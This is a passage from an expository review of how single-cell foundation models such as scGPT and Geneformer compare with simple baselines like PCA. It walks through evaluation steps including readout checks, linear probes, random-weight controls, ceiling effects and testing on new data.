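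Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested the effect of pre-training directly. On each of three datasets, they trained scGPT ten times starting from its pre-trained weights and ten times starting from random weights. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured changes in expression. The average scores of the two versions differed by only 0.004 (P = 0.89).

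The versions could still differ despthe high p-value. Together with the difference of 0.004, that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.03, and so a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.06. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from pooling three datasets of different difficulty, which a comparison within each dataset would have avoided. But even the upper end of the interval is smaller than the 0.10 by which a simple average of the training results beat scGPT.

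The choice of score also mattered. On the 20 genes that changed most in each experiment, scGPT was ahead of the simple average on two of the three datasets, though the overall difference wasn't significant. Wong and colleagues then used basic biology to improve the baseline, so that it predicts zero activity for a gene the experiment switches off and twice the average for a gene it switches on. This version scored higher than scGPT on both measures. They also removed scGPT's transformer, the part meant to learn how genes affect each other, and trained the rest from scratch. The smaller network scored about the same as an untrained scGPT and took about a twentieth of the time to train.

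#### A correction to the linear readout

Hou and colleagues repeated the test on gene pairs and found that part of the models' apparent failure came from how the evaluator had used the embeddings. They predicted gene expression from the embeddings with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The regression can easily overfit because there were only about 160 training conditions, while an embedding can have several hundred coordinates (scGPT's has 512). So they first used PCA to reduce each embedding to 50 coordinates.

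With this change, GenePT-w, scFoundation, Geneformer, CellPLM and SCimilarity did about as well as the additive baseline instead of substantially worse. scGPT was not among them. No model had a smaller error than the baseline. PCA of the gene expression itself did slightly worse than these five models and better than the rest.

The correction weakens the claim that all these models are much worse than simple addition, but it doesn't show that they are better. The models also received part of the answer for the few changed genes, because Hou and colleagues built each input by inserting those genes' measured activity into normal cells. GenePT-w succeeded here but did badly in most other tests. It represents a cell by a weighted sum of gene embeddings, which suits a task where adding effects works well.

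*Systema* similarly reports that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two specialised networks on ten datasets. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that pre-trained models do better on certain scores in some newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". An evaluator should therefore choose a score that suits the intended use before comparing models. For instance, a researcher looking for surprising interactions would learn little from a score that mostly rewards predicting the average.

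### Working through the disagreement

When two regimes give conflicting results for a model, it makes sense to look first for errors that are easy to find, because a biological explanation of a poor embedding is useless if the evaluator extracted the embedding incorrectly.

#### 1. Check the readout

The evaluator should first confirm that the code extracts the intended embedding, then try other reasonable choices of layer, pooling and scaling on separate data. Hou and colleagues found, for example, that CellFM's released code still masked genes and randomly altered expression values when producing embeddings, as it had during training. They fixed both problems but used only the encoder, because some of the decoder's weights were zero or nearly zero. CellFM then came near the bottom in several tests and reached only 81% after fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues placed it in their top three.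 The two rankings cover different tasks, and Liu and colleagues' also counts ease of use, but the conflict is large enough to justify checking the implementation before drawing conclusions about the model.

The gene-pair tests show that a readout can also overfit. Kedzierska and colleagues followed the developers' methods for extracting embeddings and didn't test whether standardising the coordinates or using an earlier layer would make scGPT and Geneformer match HVG at clustering, so that question is still open.

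#### 2. Fit a linear probe

The next step is to look for information in the embeddings that clustering missed. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on frozen embeddings, and SCimilarity, CellPLM and UCE did best. For scGPT and Geneformer, fine-tuning was significantly more accurate than logistic regression on frozen embeddings (P = 0.0019 for each). This comparison alone can't show whether fine-tuning added information or amplified information already there.

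Hou and colleagues found that, with five labelled examples per class, most models were better than raw expression at recognising regions of kidney and lung tumours, even though the models had done poorly on spatial data zero-shot. This fits the idea that clustering had missed useful information. But the zero-shot tests used brain and breast cancer samples, so the two evaluations differed in tissue as well as regime.

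A cleaner test would train a probe on the same cell embeddings that Kedzierska and colleagues clustered. Hou and colleagues came close by including the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier among their zero-shot scores. But such a classifier is a form of probing, and combining its accuracy with clustering scores in one ranking makes it harder to see where the two measures disagree.

Unequal amounts of labelled data can also distort the comparison. In *scTab*, the probe on scGPT's embeddings was trained on 1.5 million labelled cells, but memory limits restricted fine-tuning to 150,000.

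#### 3. Run the baseline in every regime

This step explains most of the original disagreement about cell types. Fine-tuning took a model from poor clusters to 98% accuracy, but PCA also reached about 98% once it had a trained classifier. The labels can therefore account for most of the improvement, whatever the embedding, so the improvement alone doesn't show that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pre-training.

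In the few-shot comparison, Hou and colleagues replaced PCA with raw expression because they considered PCA inapplicable to so few labelled cells. But a biologist with five labelled cells could fit PCA to the thousands of unlabelled cells that usually come from the same experiment, which would also remove some of the noise. This remains untested, so the advantage of pre-trained models with one label per class may come partly from a weaker baseline.

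#### 4. Add a random-weight control

Whether pre-training helped scGPT depends on the task. Pre-training improved clustering in tests by Kedzierska and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that it always improved cell-type annotation, especially when the training and test cells came from different datasets. It also helped scGPT predict the functions of genes, but not combine different kinds of single-cell measurements. Both Liu and colleagues and Wong and colleagues found that pre-training made little difference when predicting the effects of changing genes.

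Results for one model may not apply to another. scBERT gained little from pre-training even for annotation. Liu and colleagues also found that freezing all the pre-trained layers was sometimes worse than training from scratch, so a poor score with frozen layers doesn't prove that pre-training was useless.

scGPT's clustering results resemble the case in the earlier split of gains where pre-training helped a model but simple features still beat it. Hou and colleagues didn't include random-weight copies of their 13 models, so it's unclear how much pre-training contributed to the few-shot gains. Testing a model and its random-weight copy on the same cells in all three regimes could clarify this.

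#### 5. Look for a ceiling

Nearly every method scores 98% on the fine-tuned test, so the test has reached its ceiling. Hou and colleagues found that the methods mostly misclassified the same cells, and that plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, were consistently hard to classify. They suggest that some cell types are too similar to tell apart or that some labels are uncertain. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 98%.

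An evaluator can look for real differences by scoring rare and closely related cell types separately, and by asking experts to recheck the cells that every method gets wrong. Testing with fewer labels can also reveal differences, as the one-shot results suggest. The fine-tuned tests so far don't show whether pre-training helps with the difficult 2% of cells, which may be the ones biologists care about most.

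#### 6. Test on new data

The last step is to check whether the result holds for cells from a new source. In the zero-shot comparison, Hou and colleagues included six datasets published after October 2025, too late for any of the 13 models to have trained on them. PCA's strong result therefore doesn't depend only on data the models may have trained on.

The fine-tuned test was easier in this respect. Hou and colleagues split each dataset so that every cell type in the test set also appeared in the training set, but they don't describe keeping donors or laboratories separate. If both sets contained cells from the same batch, a classifier could reach 98% without generalizing to a new batch. On a new batch, PCA's performance might fall more than a pre-trained model's, or it might fall less.

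Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect pre-training to help here, since scGPT's gain over its untrained copy was largest across datasets. But that comparison doesn't show whether scGPT would beat PCA. An evaluator could test this by training scGPT, a random-weight copy and a PCA-based classifier on the same labelled cells from several laboratories, then testing all three on cells from a laboratory absent from all their training data.
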